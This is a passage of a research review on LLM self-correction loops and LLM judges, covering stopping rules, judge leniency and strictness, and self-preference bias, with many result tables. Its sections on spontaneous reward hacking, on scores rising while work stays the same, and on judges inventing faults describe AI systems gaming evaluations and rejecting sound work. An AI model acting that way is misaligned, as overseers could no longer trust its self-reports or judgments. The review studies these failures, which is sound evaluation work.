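Huang and colleagues focused on the stopping rule. They noticed that several reported successes, including Reflexion's, had used the correct answers to decide when to end the loop. They ran the same kind of loop with and without the correct answers to guide stopping, for up to two rounds.

| | GPT-3.5, GSM8K | GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | GPT-4, GSM8K | GPT-4, CommonSenseQA |
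|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 95.5 | 82.0 |
| Stop when the answer is correct | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.5 | 85.5 |
| Two rounds, model decides | 74.7 | 41.8 | 89.0 | 80.0 |

A loop guided by the correct answers can't change a right answer to a wrong one. CommonSenseQA is also multiple-choice, so each wrong guess leaves fewer options for the next one. Without the correct answers to guide it, GPT-3.5 lost 34 points on the test. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another option.

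The prompt may have contributed, because it told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues also tried three more balanced prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, with 200 questions per test. All of them lowered accuracy. In the first round on GSM8K, Llama 2 lost 4 points when asked to verify whether its answer was correct and 18.5 when asked to report any serious problems. On CommonSenseQA the order was reversed, with losses of 40 and 26.5 points, and none of the three prompts had the smallest loss on both tests.

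The same study also tested whether criticism added anything to repeated sampling. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM8K problems by reading one another's answers and revising their own. After two rounds and nine responses in total, they reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote over nine independent answers, with no criticism, reached 88.2%.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) separated the judge from the critique more cleanly. It used problems for which a short program can check any solution. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph coloring, it assigns colors to points so that no two connected points match. In the planning tasks, it finds a sequence of moves that rearranges a set of blocks. For up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 wrote a solution, judged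 it and criticized it. Each new prompt contained all the earlier attempts and criticisms.

This loop made the results worse in almost every domain, and more rounds made them worse still. The main reason was that GPT-4 often found a valid solution, rejected it and moved on to an invalid one. When the checking program took over as judge, performance rose substantially. The amount of detail in the program's feedback made little difference. When Stechly and colleagues removed the feedback and repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer, most of the gain remained. Most of the improvement therefore came from repeated sampling and a reliable stopping rule rather than from criticism.

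That seems to conflict with *CRITIC*, where Gou and colleagues also compared revision with sampling. They used the correct answers both to decide which answers to revise and to choose the best of several fresh ones. Revision with search results beat fresh sampling by 3.3 points for ChatGPT, averaged over the three sets of questions. The results may differ because a search result can include the missing fact, while learning that an expression equals 20 doesn't tell the model how to reach 24.

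These early experiments give conflicting evidence on whether an adversarial default helps. ChatGPT accepted most of its own wrong answers on grade-school mathematics, so a stricter judge could have helped. On puzzles and planning problems, GPT-4 already rejected too many valid solutions, and a stricter instruction would probably have made the loop worse.

### Scores that rise while the work stays the same

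A judge's errors can also change as the loop runs. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, over repeated rounds of self-refinement. The tasks were translating Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, writing text that included required concepts, and mathematics. Each model scored its own work, and the loop kept a revision only if it scored higher. Xu and colleagues measured bias as the model's score minus the true score, usually taken from an automatic quality metric.

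A graduate student supplied the true scores for 50 Yoruba translations before refinement and 50 after ten rounds. GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points on a 25-point scale and its final ones by 14.6. Gemini's overrating rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in any model's translations.

GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that were no longer diabetic as one about rats that had developed diabetes. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", but it kept the error about diabetes. The human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to −10 and then to 0, the mark for a perfect translation.

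Xu and colleagues say the model increasingly prefers its own output, but the rule for keeping revisions probably accounts for part of the effect. Suppose every version of a text deserves 10 points, and the judge's scores are randomly off by up to 3 points either way. If the loop keeps only higher-scoring versions, the score will drift towards 13 even though the text never improves. This would happen even with an outside judge that had no preference for the model's output. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, and the remedy depends on which is larger. Using a different judge would reduce self-preference, while giving the final version a fresh score would remove the effect of selection.

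Larger models showed less bias, and accurate feedback from outside the model reduced it.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) examines the same risk in essays. One model plays both generator and judge, with different prompts, and revises each essay using the judge's feedback. Human raters score the essays separately, and the paper uses "reward hacking" to mean a significant gap between their scores and the judge's. The judge and the raters work from the same specification, so different instructions can't explain such a gap. This makes the design useful for testing a loop before use, by having people score the first and last versions and comparing the change in their scores with the change in the judge's.

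### Newer models, fresh sessions and extra rounds

The title of Huang and colleagues' paper no longer describes language models in general well. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports gains on every benchmark when results are pooled across models. Training may be part of the reason. Kumar and colleagues studied self-correction trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives rewards for success. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) interprets their work as showing that prompting alone is too limited and that real improvement needs such training. The pooled results suggest that this conclusion is too strong for current models, many of which have had extensive reinforcement learning for other purposes.

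Models without that training often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct in text from someone else. Ken Tsui tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) by giving models identical errors in both forms. According to Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models. If the blind spot occurs because the model treats the text as its own, a new session might be enough to remove it.

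Song tested review in a fresh session with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model from early 2026. The 30 test items were code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all in Korean, and each contained five planted errors. The table compares four kinds of review. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported faults that were planted, and is low if either share is low.

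| Review | Planted errors found | Reported faults that were planted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the session that wrote the work | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Again, in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| New session, with only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

A review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the old session, but the 1.5-point gap between it and a single review in the old session could easily be chance. The first version of the paper reported a clear win over both. Song later found that this claim was based on the first of three runs, and that 92% of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. The corrected version leaves that run out. The fresh sessions also wrote in English and the old ones in Korean, which complicates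 the comparison.

The result supports using a new session for a second opinion, but it is weak evidence for hiding the request from the judge. In the median example from the first section, a reviewer who saw only the code couldn't know that the caller's list had to stay unchanged. A judge in a verify loop needs to see the requirements, even if it doesn't see the generator's reasoning.

*More Rounds, More Noise* used the same material and model to test whether a fresh reviewer improves with a second round. After the first review, another session answered the reviewer's questions, and a new reviewer then examined the work with those answers. The total planted errors found per piece rose from 2.64 to 3.03, but false reports rose 62%, from 5.23 to 8.47, and F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. A second review with no information from the first had an even lower F1, 0.263. These scores are higher than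 those in the table because Song had improved the method for matching reports to planted errors.

Song concludes that one round of review is best. In his account, reviewers who look again are under pressure to report something new, and they invent faults once they have found the easy ones. Some also began to criticize the answers to their questions instead of the work.

The figures support a narrower conclusion. Only planted errors counted as real, so when a reviewer found a genuine mistake of Claude's, it was scored as a false report. Repeated reports of the same error also lowered the score. If each error is counted once, the totals for the two independent reviews give an F1 of about 0.35, against 0.41 for one review, which halves the gap. No reviser acted on the reports. For a loop that checks each reported fault before acting on it, a 15% increase in errors found might be worth the extra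 false reports. Every piece contained errors, so Song's experiments can't show how often these reviewers would reject sound work, which is the figure that matters most for an adversarial default.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) added reviewers from other developers. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by another model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from the other model being a better reviewer rather than from variety. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

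Song's own manuscript for *Cross-Context Review* gives a small example of what fresh sessions miss. One session found 15 errors in the draft. A later session, told to focus on the references, found ten more, including seven entries with invented or incorrect author names. The first version still attributed to Tsui two figures that do not appear in Tsui's paper. Song found that mistake through an external check, comparing every citation with its source.

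### Letting the old version compete

In *Autoreason*, SHL0MS and Hermes Agent (2026) give three reasons why repeated refinement makes documents worse: adversarial critique prompts cause models to invent problems, each pass expands the document's scope, and models almost never decline to make changes.

To remedy this, SHL0MS and Hermes Agent change the decision that follows the critique. Each round produces an adversarial revision and a synthesis of that revision with the current version. Fresh judges then rank the two new versions and the unchanged one without knowing which is which. A version earns more points the higher each judge ranks it, and the one with the most points wins, so any round can end with no change. *The ART of LLM Refinement* describes a related method that uses the answers to a set of questions to decide whether to revise, then a ranking to decide whether to trust the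 revision over the first answer.

*Autoreason* is better read as an argument about design than as evidence against adversarial criticism, which it still uses to produce one of the three versions. In its design, an invented fault wastes some computing but damages the work only if the judges prefer the needless revision. The most similar rule with measured results is Wu and colleagues', which keeps the old version unless the new one is clearly better. That rule limited the damage but also lost some of the gain.

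Judges that favor length, as some did in Soumik's tests, may rank a revision first just because it is longer. Ranking also produces a winner even when every version is invalid, so a loop for code or proofs would still need a separate validity check before accepting the winner.

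## Tests of judges against known answers: how lenient they are

To measure a judge's two error rates, researchers need work whose validity they already know. They either ask experts to label the work or plant errors in correct work. In most of these tests judges accept too much, but in several from 2026 they reject too much. The direction of the error depends on the task, the model and the prompt.

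### Feedback on student programs

In the October 2025 study by Jain and colleagues, described in the first section, most of the 14 judges accepted nearly all the valid feedback on student programs but missed over three quarters of the invalid feedback. Human experts had labelled 5,973 pieces of feedback from six of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They found 453 invalid, of which 362 gave wrong advice and 91 described code that the student hadn't written.

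More than a quarter of the invalid pieces got past all 14 judges. If each judge had independently rejected 20% of them, only about 4% would have got past all 14.

Jain and colleagues used 14 LLM judges to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The worst judge's estimates were off by as much as 17.6 percentage points, and those from a majority vote of all 14 by as much as 14.8. Their remedy, the "minority veto", rejects feedback when at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. It rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% under a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. This reduced the largest estimation error to 2.8 points.

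That last figure makes the veto look better than it would be in a verify loop. If 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, the veto would accept 52 of the invalid pieces and reject 42 of the valid ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimated valid share would be 93.5% instead of 92.5%, even though 94 verdicts would be wrong. Jain and colleagues also used the human labels to choose the four-vote threshold, so a different task would need its own labels.

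Much of the majority vote's error came from missing verdicts. Each judge had to repeat the feedback and its line number in a fixed format, and 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or didn't match. Feedback needed eight "valid" votes to pass, so each missing verdict counted as a vote against the feedback, which was usually valid. When Jain and colleagues matched the text more loosely and standardized the labels, the share of missing verdicts fell to 3.5% and the majority vote's largest error fell from 14.8 to 4.8 points. The minority veto counts only explicit "invalid" votes, so these changes hardly affected it.

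This is a reason to limit the adversarial default for missing evidence. An unreadable verdict is a fault in the judge's output and carries almost no information about the work, so the loop should rerun the judge before sending the work to the reviser.

The study's second remedy corrects the estimate of the valid share instead of the judges' verdicts. As the second section showed, a judge's pass rate equals *f* + *Jq*, so anyone who knows *f* and *J* can solve for *q*, the valid share. Jain and colleagues fitted this equation to all 196 pairings of 14 judges and 14 generators at once, using the human labels to keep the fitted error rates realistic. With labels for five generators, the estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 points on average. With no labels, the largest error was 15.8 points.

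The correction assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every generator, and even a small difference can distort the estimate. Suppose a judge has *f* = 75% and *r* = 4%, but *r* is really 6% for a new generator whose work is 92.5% valid. The estimate from this judge alone would be 83.7%. Fitting many judges together can reduce such errors, but only if their rates don't all shift in the same direction. The method also can't identify which pieces are invalid, so the owner of a loop could use it to track quality over time but not to decide when the loop should stop.

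### Runs by computer-use agents

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-use agents, which operate a computer or phone by clicking, typing and running commands. The agents made 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, and 43% succeeded. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Each judge read the agent's written reasoning and actions, looked at the last five screenshots, and decided whether the attempt had succeeded.

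Overall, the judges wrongly accepted about three attempts for every one they wrongly rejected. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. Part of this gap arises because more attempts failed than succeeded. After adjusting for that, the overall false acceptance rate was still about 2.3 times the false rejection rate.

The table shows both rates, in percent, for six of the judges. The hard set contains 284 of the attempts, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on.

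| Judge | *f*, all | *r*, all | *f*, hard set | *r*, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 30.3 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 32.3 | 33.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7 | 2.5 | 54.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7 | 0.2 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8 | 19.1 | 35.4 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8 | 27.0 | 22.7 | 69.8 |

The best judges of 2026 were far less lenient here than the judges of student feedback were in 2025, but the tasks differ too much to show how much of that is progress. Going by the rates Sun and colleagues report, GPT-5.2 accepted about 45 failed attempts and rejected about 119 successful ones. This contradicts their claim that every judge's most common error is accepting an incomplete task.

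On the hard set, most judges became more lenient, partly because Sun and colleagues deliberately filled it with failures that look like successes. The differences between judges are more informative. GPT-5.2 had the lowest false acceptance rate of the six, but its *J* was only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the lenient Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.2 caught more failures mainly because it rejected most attempts, successful or not. A loop that used it on such cases would send back 70% of the successful work.

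A majority vote of three top judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, because the judges tended to fail on the same attempts.

### Lenient and strict judges in other fields

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had seven models grade more than 1,300 proofs that other models had written for university-level math problems. Experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Of the proofs that the experts failed, Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%, and GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge overall, accepted 38.0%.

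DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, the closest of the seven to the experts' rate. But it accepted 39.6% of the invalid proofs and rejected 12.3% of the valid ones, so its pass rate was close largely because the two errors offset each other. Judges were also harsher than the experts in some fields of mathematics and more lenient in others. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs in complex analysis about 0.15 points lower than the experts did, on average, while Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs in combinatorics 0.36 points higher. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept routine unstated steps in complex analysis, while the judges mark proofs down for any missing step.

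*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested whether three open-weight models could find the first wrong step in a solution. With reasoning switched off, the models erred towards rejection. They caught over 90% of the faulty solutions but also reported errors in 18.5%, 23.2% and 69.1% of the correct ones. With reasoning on, the two Qwen models' false rejection rates fell to about 6%.

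Computer-use judges had a detailed record of each run to work from. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested how much such a record matters by planting 416 errors, one at a time, in correct runs by agents that handle medical records. Seeing only the agent's final answer made six open-weight judges stricter but no better at finding errors. They flagged 56% of the correct runs as unsafe and couldn't tell the faulty runs from the correct ones. With the full record, they caught between 71% and 96% of the errors and wrongly flagged 1% to 14% of the correct runs.

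In legal question answering, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) also reports a strict judge. Of all the answers the judge graded, 10.8% were correct but rejected and 0.9% were incorrect but accepted. These shares imply an *r* of 15.0% and an *f* of 3.2%.

The table gives the rates from these four studies in percent. The false rejection rates for Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.2 Pro follow from their pass rates.

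| Task | Judge | *f* | *r* | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University proofs | Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8 | 2.5 | Gonzalez and colleagues |
| University proofs | GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0 | 8.7 | Gonzalez and colleagues |
| Steps in mathematics | Qwen3.6-27B, no reasoning | 9.2 | 18.5 | Mazaheri and Mazaheri |
| Steps in mathematics | Ministral-3-14B, no reasoning | 3.1 | 69.1 | Mazaheri and Mazaheri |
| Clinical actions, full record | gpt-oss 20B | 29 | 1 | Ghafouri |
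| Clinical actions, full record | gpt-oss 120B | 4 | 14 | Ghafouri |
| Legal answers | Judge of GPT-4o's answers | 3.2 | 15.0 | *Beyond Case Law* |

The two gpt-oss models come from the same developer and were given the same runs and instructions, but the smaller one was lenient and the larger one strict. Even a fairly accurate judge would raise mostly false alarms if errors were rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct.

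Judges that give scores instead of verdicts are often harsher than people. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese exam essays from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them scored below the human reference on average, by up to 189 points. On a set of English essays, all 11 judges tested also averaged below the human reference. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that LLM judges scored below human raters on six of seven sets of work graded by level, such as learners' essays and chatbot dialogues.

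When a loop has a pass mark, a judge that scores too low rejects work that should pass. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human reference but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, and 1% did the reverse. After Sunkavalli used 100 essays scored by people to correct Nova Lite's average score, false rejections fell to 10% and false passes rose to 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so a model update could also make a loop much stricter without any change to its prompt.

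Whether a judge counts as lenient also depends on which human ratings it is compared with. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges assessed whether 50 medical answers expressed an appropriate amount of uncertainty. GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted 16 answers and wrongly rejected one when measured against the human raters' consensus, while Grok wrongly accepted ten and wrongly rejected four. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly lenient when compared with the more lenient of two clinicians, and Grok was slightly strict.

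### What strict judges object to

Some false rejections are based on faults that don't exist. Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked 50 of Ministral's false rejections by hand and found that 41 were wrong. Eight were defensible under a stricter reading, and one was probably due to an error in the human label. One objection described a calculation as correct but its units as "logically inconsistent".

Judges also object to real gaps that are too small to matter. The legal judge sometimes rejected answers that were factually consistent but left out detail. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), judges checked medical chatbots' answers for completeness. Of the answers they wrongly failed, between 50% and 81%, depending on the grading method, were failed for omissions that the clinician considered supplementary.

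Error validation therefore has to check both that the reported fault exists and that it is serious enough to justify a revision. Checking only that the fault exists would do little about the medical judges' objections, since those omissions were real. Judges are also strict in programming, where *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that they reject correct code.

### Why judges accept faulty work

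Judges may be lenient because finding errors is harder than confirming correct work. A judge that looks only briefly can still be right when it accepts valid work, but it will also accept invalid work if it stops before finding a fault. *Variation in Verification* (2025) supports the idea that the two abilities differ. Judges' ability to recognize correct answers depended on the difficulty of the problem, while their ability to detect errors depended on the strength of the model that made the errors.

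Missing content seems especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and models had more trouble spotting a missing premise in a chain of reasoning than a contradiction or a made-up claim. With a generic prompt, the judges caught 31% of the omissions. A prompt that listed types of error raised this to 79%, while the share of sound reasoning wrongly flagged stayed at 20%, so the models were able to find many omissions that they had missed with the generic prompt. A third prompt, aimed at omissions, caught 90% but wrongly flagged 50% of sound reasoning. This last change increased false rejections far more than it increased detection.

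Omissions are sometimes easier to catch than other errors, though. With the full medical record, Ghafouri's judges caught 95% of the cases in which an agent had skipped a required laboratory test, but only 49% of those in which it had reported a value that contradicted the record. Omissions are probably easier to catch when the judge has information about what should be there.

A second explanation is that judges check work superficially and give too much credit for how it looks. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined the 20 largest disagreements between a judge and human graders. In 80% of them, the proof was polished but had a fundamental logical error. *RefGrader* (2025) also finds that judges tend to give credit for incomplete proof outlines. In the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, two of the most lenient judges gave higher scores to proofs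 with more mathematical typesetting. But the correlations were only about 0.16, so typesetting accounts for less than 3% of the variation in their scores.

Sun and colleagues offer a similar explanation for computer-use judges, which they believe rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changes to the screenshots affected only 5% to 7%. But the text helped the judges more often than it hurt, since removing it lowered their accuracy by 7.2 points on average. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Ghafouri found more direct evidence of harm. Adding the agent's reasoning to an otherwise complete record made judges worse at catching misreported values and had no overall benefit.

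Judges sometimes notice an error and accept the work anyway. Ghafouri read 40 explanations in which a judge had called a faulty run safe. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. A clear rule about which faults require rejection might have prevented these nine false acceptances, but closer checking would not have, because the judge had already found the fault.

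The explanation that training makes models agreeable has the least direct support. Jain and colleagues use the term "agreeableness bias" for the gap they found between the two error rates, but they did not test its cause. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that judges tend to accept wrong solutions that resemble their own, but does not establish whether this tendency begins in initial training or in later stages. A direct test would compare the same model's judgments of the same labelled work before and after the later training.

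General agreeableness also doesn't explain the harsh essay scores well, since many of those judges were chatbots from the same model families as the lenient ones. Rao and Callison-Burch list several possible reasons for the low scores, such as grading conventions that the human raters knew and the judges didn't, or a reluctance to give top marks, but their data can't distinguish between them. Prompts can make a judge lenient without any change in training. According to *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), example verdicts that were mostly acceptances raised a judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human rate, while examples that were mostly rejections left it close to the human rate.

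A verify loop can also make its judge more lenient as it runs. Mazaheri and Mazaheri placed a finished review and repair of a different problem earlier in the conversation, then asked the model to check a new solution. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, this lowered false rejections by 2.8 to 11.5 points across the three models and five wordings of the request. Detection of faulty solutions also fell, by 0.3 to 1.6 points compared with no earlier exchange. The change helped these overly strict judges, but it could make a lenient judge worse. If a loop keeps its judge in one long session, the judge's error rates should be measured in that session, because a test in a fresh one may overstate its strictness.

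## Tests of how judges treat their own work

If judges show self-preference, meaning they are easier on their own work than on other work of the same quality, a false acceptance rate measured on other models' output will underestimate the rate in a self-refinement loop. Using a different model as the judge might then help more than changing the judge's instructions. Self-preference may explain part of the growing overrating that Xu and colleagues found, but their experiment couldn't isolate it. Other experiments have tested for it directly, and those with better controls have mostly found a smaller and less uniform effect than the early ones suggested.

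### Recognizing one's own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) was the first controlled study to link a model's recognition of its own text to its preference for that text. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles. Each model was then shown its own summary alongside one by a different model or a person, and was asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

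The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were right more than 90% of the time, and their preference for their own summaries rose in step with their ability to recognize them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that recognition causes the preference. The training also made the models generally more confident in their pairwise choices, which may have moved both scores together. And GPT-4 mostly failed to recognize its own work when it saw one summary at a time, as a judge in a verify loop usually does. On average, it gave a 4% chance that it had written its own summaries and a 20% chance that it had written Llama 2's.

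A more basic problem is that a model that writes better deserves higher marks, including from itself. Human readers preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, so GPT-4 should often choose its own. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred its own summaries more strongly than the human preferences justified. But a judge might exaggerate a real difference in quality no matter who wrote the better text.

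### Separating favoritism from quality

One way round this is to use tasks where a program can check the answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open-weight models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and defined

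harmful self-preference = (times the judge chose its own wrong answer) / (times its own answer was wrong and the other was right).

They also measured how often the judge's own answer was correct when the judge chose it. The table gives both rates for the MATH500 problems, in percent.

| Judge | Own answer right, when chosen | Own answer chosen, when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 29.5 |
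| Gemma-2-27B | 81.2 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3 | 86.2 |

Qwen2.5-72B rarely got these problems wrong, so its own answer was nearly always the right choice. But it usually chose its own answer even when that answer was wrong.

The 86.2% is a plain average over seven opponents, though. Qwen chose its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but only 53% of the time against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. Those two were probably right more often on the problems Qwen got wrong, so they would have supplied most of the cases, and the rate over all cases would be well below 86%.

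These judges answered with a single letter. When Qwen2.5-32B instead reasoned before its verdict, its harmful self-preference fell from 71.0% to 56.2%. A version trained for long reasoning reached 34.6%, but it was judging its own answers, which differed from the original model's.

For tasks without an answer key, such as essays and advice, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the score a judge gives its own response and subtracts a "gold judgment" of that response's quality, decided by majority vote of three other language models. This accounts for better writers deserving higher marks, but poor judging can still look like favoritism. A judge that picks at random between its own answers and another model's will choose its own 50% of the time. If its answers deserve to win only 30% of the time, it will appear to have a 20-point bias towards itself.

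Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, account for the judge's general habits as well. They collected 5,364 responses from nine models, had three people score each one, and had the same nine models act as judges. Leaving out an adjustment for the quality being scored, such as completeness or helpfulness, their statistical model is

judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *γ* (if the work is the judge's own) + *λ* (if it comes from another model in the judge's family) + error.

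Each judge has its own *a* and *b*, which account for general leniency and differences in how closely it follows the human scores. Self-preference is *γ*. In the paper's illustration, *b* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25, so if people score two responses at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to the other model's response and 0.65 to its own.

The real effects were much smaller. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own responses, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own work down. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families. The self-preference was around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to reorder closely matched models in a ranking, but it would rarely change a verdict on a single piece of work.

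Even these estimates may be too high, because the human raters' scores were noisy. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. This noise makes the model underestimate *b*, so some of the effect of a writer's real quality is counted in *γ* instead. However, the results held up when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from models in other families.

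### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 more recent models on 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every response from 0 to 10, and two responses counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each judge saw each pair in both orders. The measure is

self-preference = (share of equal pairs in which the judge chose its own response both times) − (baseline).

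For the baseline, the judge compared pairs of equally good responses by other models. One response in each pair was the target, and the baseline is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the target both times.

| Judge | Chose own response | Baseline | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
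| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of 20 models, eight favored their own work, nine favored other models' work, and three were close to neutral. Seven of the 20 failed a basic test, picking the clearly better of two responses less than 80% of the time. Among the 13 that passed, six strongly favored their own work and four strongly favored that of others.

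Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general taste in style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Under their formula, each response in a pair takes a turn as the target, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. That baseline is the same whether the judge prefers long answers or short ones. A judge that prefers long, heavily formatted answers and writes them itself would score high on this measure, even if it would choose the same answers from any author. LongCat's 30.7 points could therefore reflect taste as much as authorship. One check would be to see whether other judges choose LongCat's responses from the same pairs equally often.

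In a loop that delivers its own drafts, a judge's preference for a certain style can have the same effect as a preference for its own work, because the drafts are in that style. The remedy depends on which preference is at work, since a new judge that preferred the same style would be just as lenient.

### A baseline for judging ability

A model often gets a question wrong because the question is hard for it, and it will probably also find answers to that question hard to judge. It may then choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation by replacing the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. The winning answer stayed the same. For each question they calculated

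Δ = P(judge votes for its own losing answer) − P(judge votes for another model's losing answer).

If the judge is merely confused by the question, Δ should average zero. If it favors its own text, Δ should be positive.

They reran four earlier studies this way, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and both Chen groups, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the examples in the earlier findings remained statistically significant. An "example" seems to mean one judge on one dataset, since about half of those combinations pass the test in the paper's full results. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured.

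The next table shows how much the judges differed. Its figures are percentages, and the third column follows from the other two.

| Judge | Task | Votes for another model's losing answer | Votes for its own losing answer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 34.1 | 54.1 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MATH500 | 30.4 | 28.3 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions | 42.1 | 65.4 | +23.3 |
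| Gemma-2-27B | Factual questions | 42.3 | 43.2 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 70.0 | 47.2 | −22.8 |

The last row reverses the best-known early result. When GPT-4's own summary was the worse of the two, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for it than for another model's summary that was also the worse of its pair. This rests on 104 examples, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 was biased against itself. But it weakens the claim that GPT-4 favored its own summaries because it recognized them.

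Self-preference still appeared when the test was applied in other settings. All five sizes of Qwen2.5 showed it on factual questions, and all three judges tested on translation and truthfulness showed it on both. Larger models tended to show more of it.

The 89.6% figure can understate the remaining bias. The baseline accounts for that share of the rate at which judges voted for their own losing answers, but a judge that guesses at random would vote that way half the time without any favoritism. On MATH500, the baseline accounts for 63% of Qwen2.5-72B's rate, yet Qwen was 1.6 times as likely to vote for its own wrong answer as for another model's. The average also combines judges that favor themselves by 20 points with judges that don't favor themselves at all.

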